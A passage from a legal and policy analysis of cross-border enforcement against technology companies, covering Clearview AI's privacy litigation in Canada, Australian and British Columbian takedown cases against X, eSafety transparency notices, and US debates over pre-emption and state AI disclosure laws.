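In litigation in Illinois, Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting images of Illinois residents' faces and to exclude the images it already had from clients' searches. When the commissioner asked about these measures, Clearview replied that it could not take similar steps for people in British Columbia, but did not say why.

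The Court of Appeal held that the order was enforceable. Regulators routinely use "best efforts" in privacy cases because the phrase lets them fit the required steps to the company, and the Supreme Court of Canada has approved it in constitutional cases. Because Clearview had not explained the difference from Illinois, it was reasonable to make the company return to the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could do.

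So the order makes the company, which knows how its system works, do the explaining, and that helps a regulator with few engineers. If the commissioner had specified a filter in December 2021, Clearview could have formally complied by installing it, even if it worked badly. But someone in the commissioner's office will still have to judge whether Clearview's account of its best efforts is true.

The Illinois measures are good evidence that Clearview could comply with part of the order, though not that it could comply with all of it. As the judgment describes them, the measures cover collection and searching but not deletion, and it doesn't report how well they worked. A filter might catch a photograph whose page mentions Chicago or Vancouver but miss the same person's face on a page that gives no location. British Columbia could reasonably expect the same imperfect effort, but probably not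 complete removal.

Clearview agreed to this for Illinois but not for British Columbia, though the technical problem looks much the same in both places. Enforcement jurisdiction seems a likelier explanation than software, although the judgment does not discuss Clearview's motives. Illinois has a biometric privacy statute under which people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, and courts in other US states will generally enforce an Illinois judgment, so Clearview had money at risk there.

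### Alberta, Québec and whether Clearview complied

Alberta's commissioner had ordered Clearview to stop operating in the province and delete the information it had collected about Albertans, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. In May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench upheld the order. The law firm Torkin Manes explains that he found Clearview had a real and substantial connection to the province, even though it had no physical presence there.

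Clearview won part of the case when the judge, Feasby, held that three sections of Alberta's privacy law unjustifiably limited free expression. Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, reads the decision as letting search engines freely gather what people publish about themselves online. The order survived because the commissioner had separately found Clearview's purpose unreasonable, a finding that the judge said "stands on its own" (quoted in MLex's *Clearview AI loses challenge to Alberta's privacy regulatory regime*, 2025). The Alberta commissioner's page on the case, *Judicial Reviews* (OIPC Alberta, 2021), lists an appeal for 9 October 2026.

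Québec's regulator made a similar order, which Clearview also challenged, and the case came before the Court of Québec in 2025. One joint investigation therefore led to three sets of court proceedings. The provinces had shared the work of finding the facts, but each had to defend its own order.

Clearview had already left British Columbia when the commissioner banned it from offering its service there, so it has complied with that part of the order. There is no public sign that it has complied with the rest. Iyer wrote in 2026 that Clearview kept collecting images of the faces of people in British Columbia after July 2020. On 20 April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, and both sides had filed their arguments by early June, according to the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

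Clearview's arguments in Britain suggest why it resists. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company is challenging a fine from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and says an order to delete data could end its business. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so deleting only British faces would hardly ruin the company. The claim makes more sense if Clearview can't tell which faces are British, or if it expects other countries to demand the same. In terms of the inequality in section 1, Clearview is saying that *c*, the cost of obeying, is as large as the value of the whole company, and a province it has already left can't do much to outweigh that.

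If Clearview loses every appeal and still refuses, British Columbia will probably need help from a US court. The aftermath of *Equustek* is discouraging, because in November 2017 a federal court in California temporarily blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. The court thought the order probably conflicted with a US statute that protects internet companies from liability for other people's content. Unlike Clearview, Google had a Canadian business to protect, so it still had a reason to take the order seriously.

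Nor does reaching a company guarantee the regulator every remedy it wants, as British Columbia's tribunal found when X defeated its deletion order.

### Can every jurisdiction regulate every website?

Clearview warned that the court's reasoning would have no limit. Once its crawler had picked up a single photograph of someone in British Columbia, from a server anywhere in the world, the province's law would apply, and so would the laws of every other place with a privacy statute. Clearview said the owner of an ordinary website that records its visitors' locations would have to follow British Columbia's law if one visitor happened to be there, even if the owner had never tried to attract anyone in the province.

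Iyer replied that Clearview had systematically collected billions of photographs, not just one, regardless of jurisdiction, to make money by disclosing them to the police and others. That is different from handling someone's data incidentally.

The court also accepted that several regulators may act against the same conduct. It quoted *Sharp*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada called this overlap "a feature, not a flaw" of securities regulation. In *Equustek*, the first judge said that if every state in the world did have jurisdiction over Google's search service, that followed from Google's choice to do business worldwide.

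These replies work well against Clearview but are less convincing as general rules. Iyer didn't specify how much collection counts as systematic. A website that records every visitor's location also collects information systematically, and may make money from it. Iyer had good reason not to decide a case that wasn't before the court, but a small company can't tell from the judgment where the limit is.

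The comparison with securities is also imperfect. Fraud is illegal nearly everywhere, so two regulators rarely make opposite demands, but governments disagree about scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Courts in Alberta and British Columbia took different views of the consent rules for public information, even though the two provinces' commissioners had worked on the same investigation. Both orders against Clearview stood, so the company faced no direct conflict. But one country could require a developer to delete data that another required it to keep as evidence, and the court's reasoning does little to resolve such a conflict.

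AI developers are closer to Clearview than to the owner of an ordinary website. Many train their models on text and pictures gathered from across the web, with little regard to where the people in them live. A developer could argue that, unlike Clearview, it doesn't sell a tool for identifying people, and a court might find its purpose more reasonable. But that argument concerns whether the developer broke the law, and the law might well apply to it either way. BLG advises companies to review their AI training methods in light of the decision.

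However, the developer could find a deletion order harder to obey. Clearview stores each face as a separate record, but a trained model, like the image generator in section 1, may contain no pictures to delete.

In practice, the lack of enforcement jurisdiction limits the problem Clearview described. Two hundred governments may claim authority over a small website, but hardly any will spend a year of an engineer's time on it, and fewer could collect a fine. This is some comfort to the website's owner, but it is an odd defence of the law because it relies on regulators being unable to use the authority the court has just confirmed.

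### When a national government displaces state law

A national government can take away a state's or province's authority by displacing its law with national law, which is called pre-emption. Independent countries such as New Zealand do not face this risk, although Malta could lose some of its power over AI companies to the European Union in a similar way.

In Canada, the federal privacy law mostly does not apply to businesses within a province that has a substantially similar law. This is one reason the provincial and federal commissioners could work together on Clearview. In the United States, federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, when a company cannot obey both, or when federal regulation leaves no room for state regulation.

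Congress has considered pre-empting state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. An attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill failed later that year.

President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose access to part of a $42 billion broadband programme. He also asked for a bill that would pre-empt conflicting state laws but exempt some, including those on child safety.

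In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating the development of AI models. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, rather than that federal law pre-empted it. Without a federal AI statute, the state law had little federal law to conflict with. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May.

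Supporters of a single national rule make an argument much like Clearview's. A developer usually trains one model and offers it in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for all of them. People in Texas then live with choices made by California legislators they can't vote out. Complying with fifty sets of rules is also expensive, especially for a new company without a large legal department. Supporters add that AI affects national security and foreign policy, which are federal matters.

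US courts have been reluctant to strike down a state's law just because it has effects elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although almost all the pigs were in other states. An AI company that wants to overturn a state law on this ground will need to show more than the burden of changing its product nationwide.

Defenders of state laws point out that the 2025 moratorium would have removed the states' rules without putting a federal one in their place. States can act while Congress is deadlocked, and other states can copy what works. State attorneys general also have investigators and experience with consumer complaints, and a federal agency would need money and time to replace them.

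Much of this disagreement depends on what a national law would contain. A strong federal standard that state attorneys general could enforce might help a small state, because it would no longer have to defend its own statute in court. But a federal law that only cancelled state rules would leave the state with less power than it has now.

What a state regulates also matters. The case for a single rule is fairly strong when a state tells developers how to train their models, because that affects customers everywhere, whereas the effects of telling a local employer how to use a hiring tool mostly stay in the state. A pre-emption law could treat the two differently and leave in place the general consumer laws that attorneys general use against all kinds of companies. A state that lost its AI statute could then still sue a provider for deceiving its customers, but it might no longer be able to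 demand the safety reports that would help prove the case.

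## Takedown orders and the limits of geoblocking

Even when a regulator's law binds a company, the regulator must specify what the company has to do. Takedown orders usually require "removal", which can mean several things that differ in who can still see the material.

| What the company does | Who can still see the material |
|---|---|
| Deletes the post | Nobody, at that address, but anyone who saved a copy can post it again |
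| Geoblocks the post | Everyone outside the country, and people inside it who use a VPN |
| De-indexes the page, so that a search engine stops listing it | Anyone who has the link or uses another search engine |
| Suspends the account that posted it | Anyone who finds copies on other accounts, including a new one that the same person opens |

De-indexing is useful when the website itself is beyond the regulator's reach or has done nothing unlawful. Canada's privacy commissioner is asking a court to make Google de-index certain search results after Google refused, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case*.

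An order also has to identify the material. If it lists web addresses, it doesn't cover copies posted at new addresses. If it names the image itself, it covers those copies too, but somebody has to find them. Australia's eSafety Commissioner listed addresses in its order to X, while British Columbia's tribunal ordered X to remove the image itself. X geoblocked the material in both cases.

### The Wakeley stabbing video

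On the evening of 15 April 2024, an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, a suburb of Sydney. An 11-second video of the attack spread on social media. eSafety's staff asked the major platforms to take it down, and some deleted the posts everywhere. X told eSafety to use its online form for legal requests. eSafety did so on 16 April and received two ticket numbers but no further response, according to the Federal Court judgment in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (Kennett, 2024).

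Later that day eSafety issued a removal notice for 65 posts. Under Australia's Online Safety Act, a company has 24 hours to obey such a notice unless the regulator allows longer. The maximum penalty for a company was then A$782,500. X agreed to geoblock the posts in Australia. eSafety said this was not enough, because many Australians use VPNs and could still watch the video.

On 22 April Justice Kennett granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court can hear the case properly. It required X to hide the posts from all users worldwide within 24 hours. The lawyer who appeared for X had only just received the papers and had no formal instructions. Kennett extended the injunction twice, then refused on 13 May to extend it again.

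X seems not to have obeyed the injunction. On 10 May, while the injunction was still in force, Kennett banned publication of the 65 addresses because anyone who could get round X's geoblock could have used them to find the video.

Under the Act, material counts as removed when no user in Australia can reach it. Kennett agreed with eSafety that this covers everyone physically in the country, including people whose VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere. Nobody disputed that X could stop those people from seeing the posts only by hiding the posts worldwide.

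But a removal notice can require only "all reasonable steps", and eSafety lost on this point. Kennett had no doubt that X could have justified deleting the posts. Other platforms had deleted them, and X could have done the same without breaking US law. But he held that the test under the Act is which steps it is reasonable to *require* of a company, given the expense, the technical difficulty, the time allowed and the other interests affected. Here the others affected were X's users outside Australia. On eSafety's reading, an Australian official would decide what people with no connection to Australia could see, a decision that comity ordinarily leaves to their own governments. Parliament would have had to state clearly that it intended this, and it had not done so.

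Under the Act, the video was not fully removed as long as VPN users could watch it, but X did not have to remove it completely.

Kennett would have refused the injunction even without this reading of the Act. Expert witnesses on US law agreed that a US court would not enforce the injunction, and he thought orders nobody can enforce bring the courts into disrepute. The video was also still available on other platforms, though harder to find.

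His reasoning is influential but provisional. He decided over a weekend whether eSafety had a strong enough case for a temporary order, and no appeal court considered the question because eSafety dropped the case on 5 June 2024, saying it had weighed the case against its other litigation. It has continued to sue platforms over violent material, and took Telegram to the same court in 2026 (So, 2026, *eSafety takes Telegram to Federal Court over pro-terror material’s presence*).

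After seven weeks, eSafety had only the geoblock that X had agreed to. It had also sent Meta a formal notice and said it was satisfied with Meta's response. All the platforms faced the same law, but the ones that deleted the video worldwide did more than Kennett thought the law could require, probably because their own rules already banned it or because they saw no point in a fight. A regulator that gets worldwide removal this way depends on company policy, which the company can change.

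### The image in British Columbia

In March 2025 the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered internet intermediaries, including X, to immediately remove TR's image from their platforms, delete it and de-index it. This wording came from British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act and, unlike the Australian definition of removal, doesn't mention where viewers are.

By 14 April X had geoblocked the image. The block covered all of Canada because X cannot limit a block to one province. One account kept posting the image, and TR kept reporting the posts. According to the evidence, X promptly blocked more posts on six dates between 23 April and 9 June. X deleted some posts, but only those that broke its own terms of service.

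X barely defended itself when TR applied for a penalty. The tribunal's staff had sent X the wrong form, then repeatedly invited it to add evidence and arguments, but X never did. It gave no reason for blocking the image instead of deleting it. The vice-chair, Eric Regehr, noted that X has a process for deleting posts that break its terms, so it seemed technically able to delete the image. He concluded that X had disobeyed on purpose. He thought *Equustek*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a worldwide order against Google, did not apply. The judge there had used a court's general power to grant injunctions, whereas the Civil Resolution Tribunal has only the powers in its statute.

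The C$100,000 penalty TR won was payable to the province, and she received no compensation for her time. She had drafted her reply with an AI tool, and the reply quoted paragraph 150 of a case that has only 124 paragraphs.

In November 2025 X asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to cancel the penalty. The province's Attorney General, Sharma (2025), answered that "blocking access only within our borders is not enough" and had government lawyers join the case to defend the Act.

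TR had meanwhile gone back to the tribunal for a second C$100,000, since X still had not deleted the image. This time X sent detailed evidence. An expert on US law said that the image would not be illegal in the United States, and that US courts had refused to enforce other orders about online content because Canada tolerates greater limits on speech. Regehr dismissed TR's application on 2 November 2026. Steacy reports that Regehr found X had not complied with the order's strict terms but had made "every reasonable effort" to comply. The tribunal's rules already listed reasonable effort as a factor in 2025, when he had almost no evidence before him and found the opposite. He said it was unfortunate that X had not presented its full case the first time.

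Regehr relied on comity and on the decision of a court that had already dealt with the problem. According to his summary, quoted by the Canadian Press, that court concluded that such an order would "govern a foreign corporation's operations in a foreign country" and intrude on the company's contracts with people all over the world. The court is very probably the Federal Court of Australia, because Kennett had written there that eSafety's notice would "govern" a foreign corporation's activities in the United States and its relationships with users everywhere. If so, a provisional ruling in a case that the Australian regulator abandoned has helped X defeat a Canadian claim.

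The status of the first penalty is less clear. The Canadian Press and Global News describe the November ruling as reversing it. But Steacy, in a more detailed account, writes that Regehr refused an additional penalty and that the Supreme Court has not published a decision on the first one. Regehr's remarks about legal fees fit Steacy's account better, because he said TR had reason to apply again after winning once. He certainly reversed his view of geoblocking, but the first penalty probably still stands until the Supreme Court rules.

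### Seventy-two free days

At the maximum rate of C$5,000 a day, X reached the C$100,000 cap on day 20 of the 92 that the tribunal counted, so the last 72 days added nothing to the penalty. Without the cap, the penalty would have been C$460,000. The capped penalty averages about C$1,087 a day.

TR had to file a new application for each further penalty. Her first application took 149 days, from 8 April to 4 September 2025. If she had won the maximum penalty every 149 days, X would have paid about C$245,000 a year to keep the image visible abroad.

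X's legal bill suggests that the size of the penalty mattered little to it. X asked Regehr to make TR pay its legal fees of roughly US$119,000. The first penalty was worth about US$72,000 when the tribunal imposed it, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). X was most likely trying to avoid a precedent. If so, *c* in the inequality from section 1 was much more than the cost of deleting one image, because it included every worldwide order that other governments might make if this one succeeded. A penalty cap several times higher might not have changed X's decision.

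Regehr refused the request for US$119,000 in fees, partly because it could discourage individuals from bringing cases against very large companies. Even an unsuccessful request of that size could deter the next person who, like TR, applies without a lawyer.

### Arguments for and against worldwide removal

TR argues that the image should be deleted because the harm to her extends beyond Canada. Regehr accepted this in 2025, when he wrote that geoblocking "is really not a solution at all". Canada has about 0.5% of the world's population, so the block left the image accessible to the other 99.5%.

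That percentage overstates the remaining harm, because most people who would recognise TR probably live in Canada. But anyone there who wants to harass her can bypass the geoblock with a VPN, and a friend or employer abroad doesn't need one.

With the stabbing video, eSafety was mainly protecting people who might watch it, and a geoblock does that fairly well. It stops Australians from coming across the video by accident, and those who use a VPN to find it have chosen to look. But an intimate image harms the person in it wherever the viewer is and whether or not the viewer chose to look. The case for worldwide removal is therefore much stronger for TR than for eSafety, though X's comity argument succeeded against both.

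X's main argument against worldwide orders is that they would let the strictest country decide what everyone can read. In its court petition, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. Attorney General ‘deeply disturbed’ by social media giant’s intimate image case* (2025), X gave the example of a hostile government demanding the removal of statements by a Canadian prime minister. Canada would find it harder to object if its own tribunals issued worldwide orders.

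One reply is that hostile governments don't wait for a precedent. Their orders succeed when they can threaten a company's staff or revenue in their country, whatever a tribunal in British Columbia has decided. I don't think this fully answers the objection, because a company can more easily refuse such a government if it refuses everyone.

A better reply is to limit worldwide orders to material that nearly every country bans. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example, and bans on sharing intimate images without consent are spreading. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Its removal rules took effect in May 2026 and cover AI-made images. When the company's home country bans the same material, a foreign order to delete it hardly offends comity. But countries define these categories differently.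 X's expert said that TR's image was legal in the United States, so an order limited this way might not have covered it.

X also applies one set of speech rules worldwide through its terms of service. If it had deleted TR's image under those terms, no government would have complained. X's defenders can answer that people who dislike a platform's rules can use another platform, whereas a government's order could apply to the material wherever it is posted. *Equustek* has critics on this ground too. Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They’re Both Wrong* calls the decision "a breathtaking expansion of territorial jurisdiction", though it doesn't side with X either.

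Regulators also make mistakes, and a worldwide order extends the effects to other countries. In March 2024 eSafety ordered X to remove a post by Chris Elston, a Canadian activist, about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man whom the World Health Organization had appointed to an expert panel. Elston had referred to Cook as a woman and attacked the appointment. X geoblocked the post in Australia, then joined Elston in asking a tribunal to review the notice, which it set aside in mid-2025. The post was offensive, but the tribunal was not satisfied that an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that Elston probably meant to cause Cook serious harm, as the Act requires. By then, Australians had been unable to see a lawful post for more than a year. If X had deleted the post, people everywhere else, including Canada, would have lost access too.

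One possible compromise is to follow *Equustek*, where the judge made a worldwide order only after an order limited to Canada had failed to reduce the harm. A regulator could likewise start with a geoblock and ask for wider removal if it could show that local people were still seeing the material. This would be hard to show, because only the company knows who is viewing a post and could tell how many of them seem to be using a VPN.

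### How often companies obey routine notices

Both cases against X reached a published decision because X refused to do what the regulator wanted. Such cases alone would make takedown orders look nearly useless. In Techdirt's view, companies generally comply with cross-border orders instead of fighting each one. The few published figures support this view, though none measures such compliance exactly.

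eSafety has said that it gets intimate images removed in about 90% of the cases it pursues, even though foreign companies host most of the material. That is impressive, but it includes informal requests, which eSafety usually tries first. The figure shows how often asking works, and says less about whether companies obey a formal notice after they have ignored a polite one.

In the first half of 2024, X received more than 70,000 legal requests worldwide to remove content and acted on about 70% of them, according to its transparency report. Some requests came from governments trying to suppress criticism, so a higher rate would not necessarily be better. "Acted" can also mean that X only geoblocked a post. X did not act on the other 20,000 or so requests, and very few of those led to a publicly known court case. Small regulators usually drop a request that X refuses. Published cases therefore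 leave out most refusals as well as most compliance.

British Columbia's tribunal had resolved 389 (80%) of the 486 intimate-image submissions it had received since January 2024, according to the Government of British Columbia. This rate measures progress through the caseload. The resolved cases would include TR's, although her image is still on X.

A better figure would be the share of orders where the material was gone after a week and still gone after six months, with geoblocks counted separately from deletions. The province could probably collect this at little cost, because it has a service that helps people send the tribunal's orders to platforms.

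Many victims never obtain a takedown order. Marck (2026) explains in *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes* that the law in neighbouring Alberta does not expressly let a court order a platform to remove an intimate image. People there must bring an ordinary civil case or use the platform's own reporting tools, so the outcome depends almost entirely on company policy.

### Orders against AI outputs, features and models

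British Columbia's Act covers AI-generated deepfakes, so the tribunal can treat a posted deepfake like any other intimate image. Its orders face the same problems, including VPNs and accounts that keep posting. Deepfakes add another problem, because a person can generate a new picture that differs slightly from the last. Platforms often catch re-uploads by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and a newly generated picture may not match.

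A regulator can also order the provider to change the feature that makes the images, for example by blocking edits that undress people in photographs. This protects many victims at once, and nobody has to report each picture. But geoblocking works even worse for features than it does for posts, because it restricts users by their own location, not the victim's. X said it would block some of Grok's image editing in places where the results are illegal. If a provider switches off a feature only in British Columbia, a man in Texas can still make a sexual image of a woman in Vancouver and send it to her colleagues. To protect her, the provider has to refuse requests for such images of her from everywhere.

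That would be a worldwide order of the kind that Kennett and Regehr rejected, though it might fare better. Under Kennett's test, a court considers expense, technical difficulty and the interests of others. A filter for one person's name and face is fairly cheap, and users abroad lose very little if they can't generate sexual images of a stranger, less than they lose when news footage is hidden from them. No court has decided the point, and a provider would argue, as X did, that hundreds of such orders would together be a large burden.

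An order to retrain or withdraw the model is the most thorough option and the hardest to justify. It affects every user and every lawful use, and retraining can cost far more than any fine a province can impose. A judge deciding what is reasonable to require will probably prefer a filter, even if a determined user can get round it.

All of this assumes that the provider runs the model on its own computers. Unlike X with posts, such a provider controls every working copy and can change them all in an afternoon. A provider that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up that control. Anyone can download the file, run it at home and train away its safeguards. A regulator can order the provider to stop offering the weights, or order a hosting site to delete them, but neither order affects the copies that people already have, which the provider can't recall.

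A small regulator still has some options against an open model. It can act against a local business that runs the model as a service, or against the person who made the image, if it can identify them. It can also order platforms to remove what people post, but somebody in TR's position would again have to find and report each copy.

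## Disclosure orders

A disclosure order requires a company to report information only it has, such as how often its model produces sexual images of real people. It is usually the least work for the regulator, which does not have to prove a violation first and can leave most of the research to the company. It also does not block any content for users abroad, so the comity argument that X used against worldwide takedowns has little force. The regulator still needs staff who can write good questions and recognise bad answers.

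Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations list steps the government expects online services to take. Meeting them is voluntary, but eSafety can require a company to report on whether it meets them. A company can therefore satisfy the reporting requirement by answering that it does nothing to detect child abuse in live video.

### Writing questions that are hard to evade

To get a useful answer from a platform, a regulator has to know which parts of the service to ask about. If a regulator had asked Twitter in 2023 whether it used software to detect sexual extortion, Twitter could truthfully have said yes, because it scanned public posts. It did not scan direct messages, where a blackmailer is more likely to write. Google used such software on YouTube but not on Gmail, Chat, Meet or Messages.

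eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) describes how its staff wrote different questions for each company, mixing yes-or-no questions with requests for explanations and data. Companies had to use eSafety's template. Anyone can spot an empty box in a template, but it takes someone who knows the services to notice that a company has given one average for eight of them.

eSafety used the same approach with AI in October 2025, when it sent notices to four providers of AI companions, chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. As eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* explains, it asked whether each company checked both what users typed and what the system produced, across all the models behind the service. A company with a good filter on its text model could not use it to cover for an unfiltered image model. A small privacy commissioner investigating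 an image generator could copy most of these questions and add one about the version that ran on the day of the complaint.

The questions must also fall within the regulator's legal powers. X disputed a March 2024 notice, arguing that eSafety could not ask it specific questions. A tribunal decided that eSafety could ask them, but only if it framed them by reference to the Expectations, according to eSafety's summary of its legal proceedings.

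### The notice to Twitter

On 13 February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter a draft notice and asked which legal entity should receive the final one. Twitter replied that Twitter, Inc. was correct. eSafety sent the formal notice on 22 February, with 31 questions about how the company had dealt with child sexual exploitation between January 2022 and January 2023. Twitter had 35 days to answer.

On 15 March Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp. and ceased to exist. X Corp. still sent a report on the due date, 29 March, but left some boxes blank. eSafety's *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2023) counts 14 questions with inadequate answers. These included questions about how quickly the platform responded to reports of child exploitation, how it detected abuse in livestreams, and how many safety staff remained after the job cuts that followed Elon Musk's takeover.

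eSafety asked again on 6 April, and X supplied more answers on 5 May, 37 days late. Many of them showed that it had held the information all along. On 3 October eSafety's side issued an infringement notice, a fine that a company can pay to avoid court, for A$610,500. This was A$16,500 for each of the 37 days. Paying would have ended the matter without any admission of liability. X asked eSafety to withdraw the notice, and when eSafety refused, X sued on 10 November. eSafety began its own case for a penalty on 21 December.

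X argued that only Twitter, Inc. had to answer the notice, that Twitter, Inc. no longer existed, and that X Corp. was a different legal person. Its fallback argument was that under the law of Nevada, where X Corp. is incorporated, the merger had not transferred the duty to answer to X Corp. Each side called an American corporate lawyer as an expert witness.

Justice Wheelahan rejected both arguments in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* on 4 October 2024. Under Nevada law, a company that absorbs another takes on its "liabilities", and the judge held that these include regulatory duties as well as debts. X's lawyers had already told eSafety in April 2023 that Twitter's liabilities had passed to X Corp.

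X also argued that eSafety had extended the original March deadline by giving it until 5 May to answer the follow-up questions. X lost on this point too, but even a routine courtesy from a small regulator can become an issue in court. eSafety's email had referred only to "an extension", and a sentence saying that the March deadline still stood might have prevented the argument.

The Full Federal Court rejected all of X's grounds of appeal on 31 July 2025, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*. X then admitted the breach. On 21 May 2026 the court ordered X, by consent, to pay a A$650,000 penalty and A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs.

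### What 39 months of enforcement achieved

Spread over the 39 months between the notice and the penalty, the penalty works out to about A$16,700 a month, close to the amount the infringement notice had charged per day.

Refusing to pay A$610,500 in 2023 did not cost X much in fines. At 5% interest, that sum would have grown to about A$690,000 by May 2026, more than the penalty. The real cost to X was the A$100,000 and its own legal fees. Wheelahan (2026), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, wrote that a penalty near the maximum would be a real deterrent and "not simply a cost of doing business", but for a company of X's size, A$16,700 a month looks very much like one. He could not have ordered much more, because the maximum was A$687,500.

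eSafety did gain a precedent. eSafety (2024) had warned that a win for X might let foreign companies escape Australian duties by merging with each other. The precedent may be useful against AI companies, which often merge and reorganise. However, Wheelahan relied on Nevada's merger law, so a company from a place with different law might try the argument again. eSafety also got a declaration, a formal finding by the court that lists the questions X failed to answer properly. If X had paid in 2023, eSafety would have had neither.

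The parties agreed that the breach ended on 5 May 2023, five months before the infringement notice, so the litigation neither sped up X's answers nor produced new information about child safety. Wheelahan kept X's full answers confidential because they could help offenders avoid detection, and the public can read only eSafety's summary.

It is also doubtful whether the case deterred X. Wheelahan accepted that another breach was less likely than otherwise, partly because this was the first such notice to Twitter. Cosoleto's *X Corp fined $650k for failing to respond to eSafety Commissioner notice* reports that X also pointed to the corporate upheaval of the merger. But eSafety had sent a second notice, about online hate, on 22 May 2023. At the deadline, several of X's answers were again "incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant", according to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of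 deep cuts to safety staff*. X later supplied some of the missing information, and eSafety issued only a formal notification.

### How the other companies answered

Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord received notices in the same round as Twitter. The results below come from eSafety's report and *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*.

| Company | Detects abuse in livestreams | Median time to respond to a user's report | Moderators' languages | eSafety's action |
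|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Google | Yes, on YouTube | Not provided | At least 71 | Formal warning |
| TikTok | Yes | About 5 minutes, public posts | 73 | None |
| Twitch | Yes | 8 minutes | 24 | None |
| Discord | No | 13 hours, direct messages | 29 | None |
| Twitter/X | Not provided | Not provided | 12 | A$610,500 infringement notice |

Google gave generic answers and combined figures for separate services. It said it could not produce some information in time, though it had not asked for an extension. Google supplied several of the missing answers after eSafety followed up.

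Three of the five companies complied, and a fourth mostly did after a reminder, which is a better record than the X case alone suggests. But Discord complied by admitting that it did not look for abuse in livestreams because doing so was "prohibitively expensive". This disclosure fully met its legal duty but did not make children on its livestreams any safer.

Telegram was slower than X. It answered a 2024 notice about terrorism and child abuse 160 days late, and eSafety's *Australia takes enforcement action against Telegram for serious delay* records an infringement notice for A$957,780. Telegram went to court in April 2025 and, like X, argued that eSafety had the wrong company, because the entity it had named was not the app's "provider". According to eSafety, Telegram later dropped the challenge. Getting written confirmation of the right entity is sensible, though eSafety had done that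 with Twitter and still spent years arguing about it.

### Compelled speech and California's platform law

In the United States, X had a stronger argument against disclosure. California's 2022 law AB 587 required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the state attorney general twice a year. Companies had to disclose whether their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. They also had to explain how they enforced those rules and report how many posts they had acted on. The attorney general or a city's lawyers could seek up to US$15,000 per violation per day.

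X sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in September 2023 (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. X argued that what counts as hate speech or disinformation is a political question, and that California was making the company take a public position on it. X also said the state wanted to use the publicity to push platforms into removing lawful posts.

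California replied that businesses routinely have to disclose facts about their products. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the US Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. On this view, a moderation report is a factual disclosure, like a nutrition label.

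The trial judge agreed with California in December 2023 and refused to suspend the law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed in September 2024. It thought the reports on categories such as hate speech went beyond commercial speech because they required a company to express a view on contested subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that the parts of AB 587 requiring these reports would probably fail. In a February 2025 settlement, California accepted that those parts were unconstitutional and agreed to pay about US$345,000 of X's legal fees. Companies must still publish their terms of service and file them with the state.

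The nutrition-label argument works well for the number of safety staff or the median response time, but less well for a definition of disinformation, which is mostly opinion. Many useful numbers also depend on definitions. A company can't count the hateful posts it removed without deciding what hate is. eSafety's questions about child abuse would probably have fared better in a US court than California's did, since nearly everyone agrees on what the material is and the questions concern the company's tools. A state that wants its law to survive should ask what a company did and how often, rather than what it believes.

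### State laws on AI developers

Three newer state laws require disclosure from AI developers.

| Law | What developers must disclose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026 | A public summary of the data used to train a generative AI system | The law names no enforcer or penalty, so the state would have to rely on general consumer law |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents | Attorney general, up to US$1 million per violation |
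| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A public safety framework and serious incidents | Attorney general, up to US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" that covers, among other things, where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of data is a trade secret, so forcing the company to disclose it takes property without compensation. It also argued that the law is vague and compels speech.

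In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case went on. He found xAI's claims about trade secrets too general and did not think the law required the company to give its opinions. That is consistent with the distinction between fact and opinion in the AB 587 case, since the origin of a dataset is a fact. xAI's complaint about vagueness is fairer, because a developer could write three bland paragraphs and claim to have complied, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise without seeing the data.

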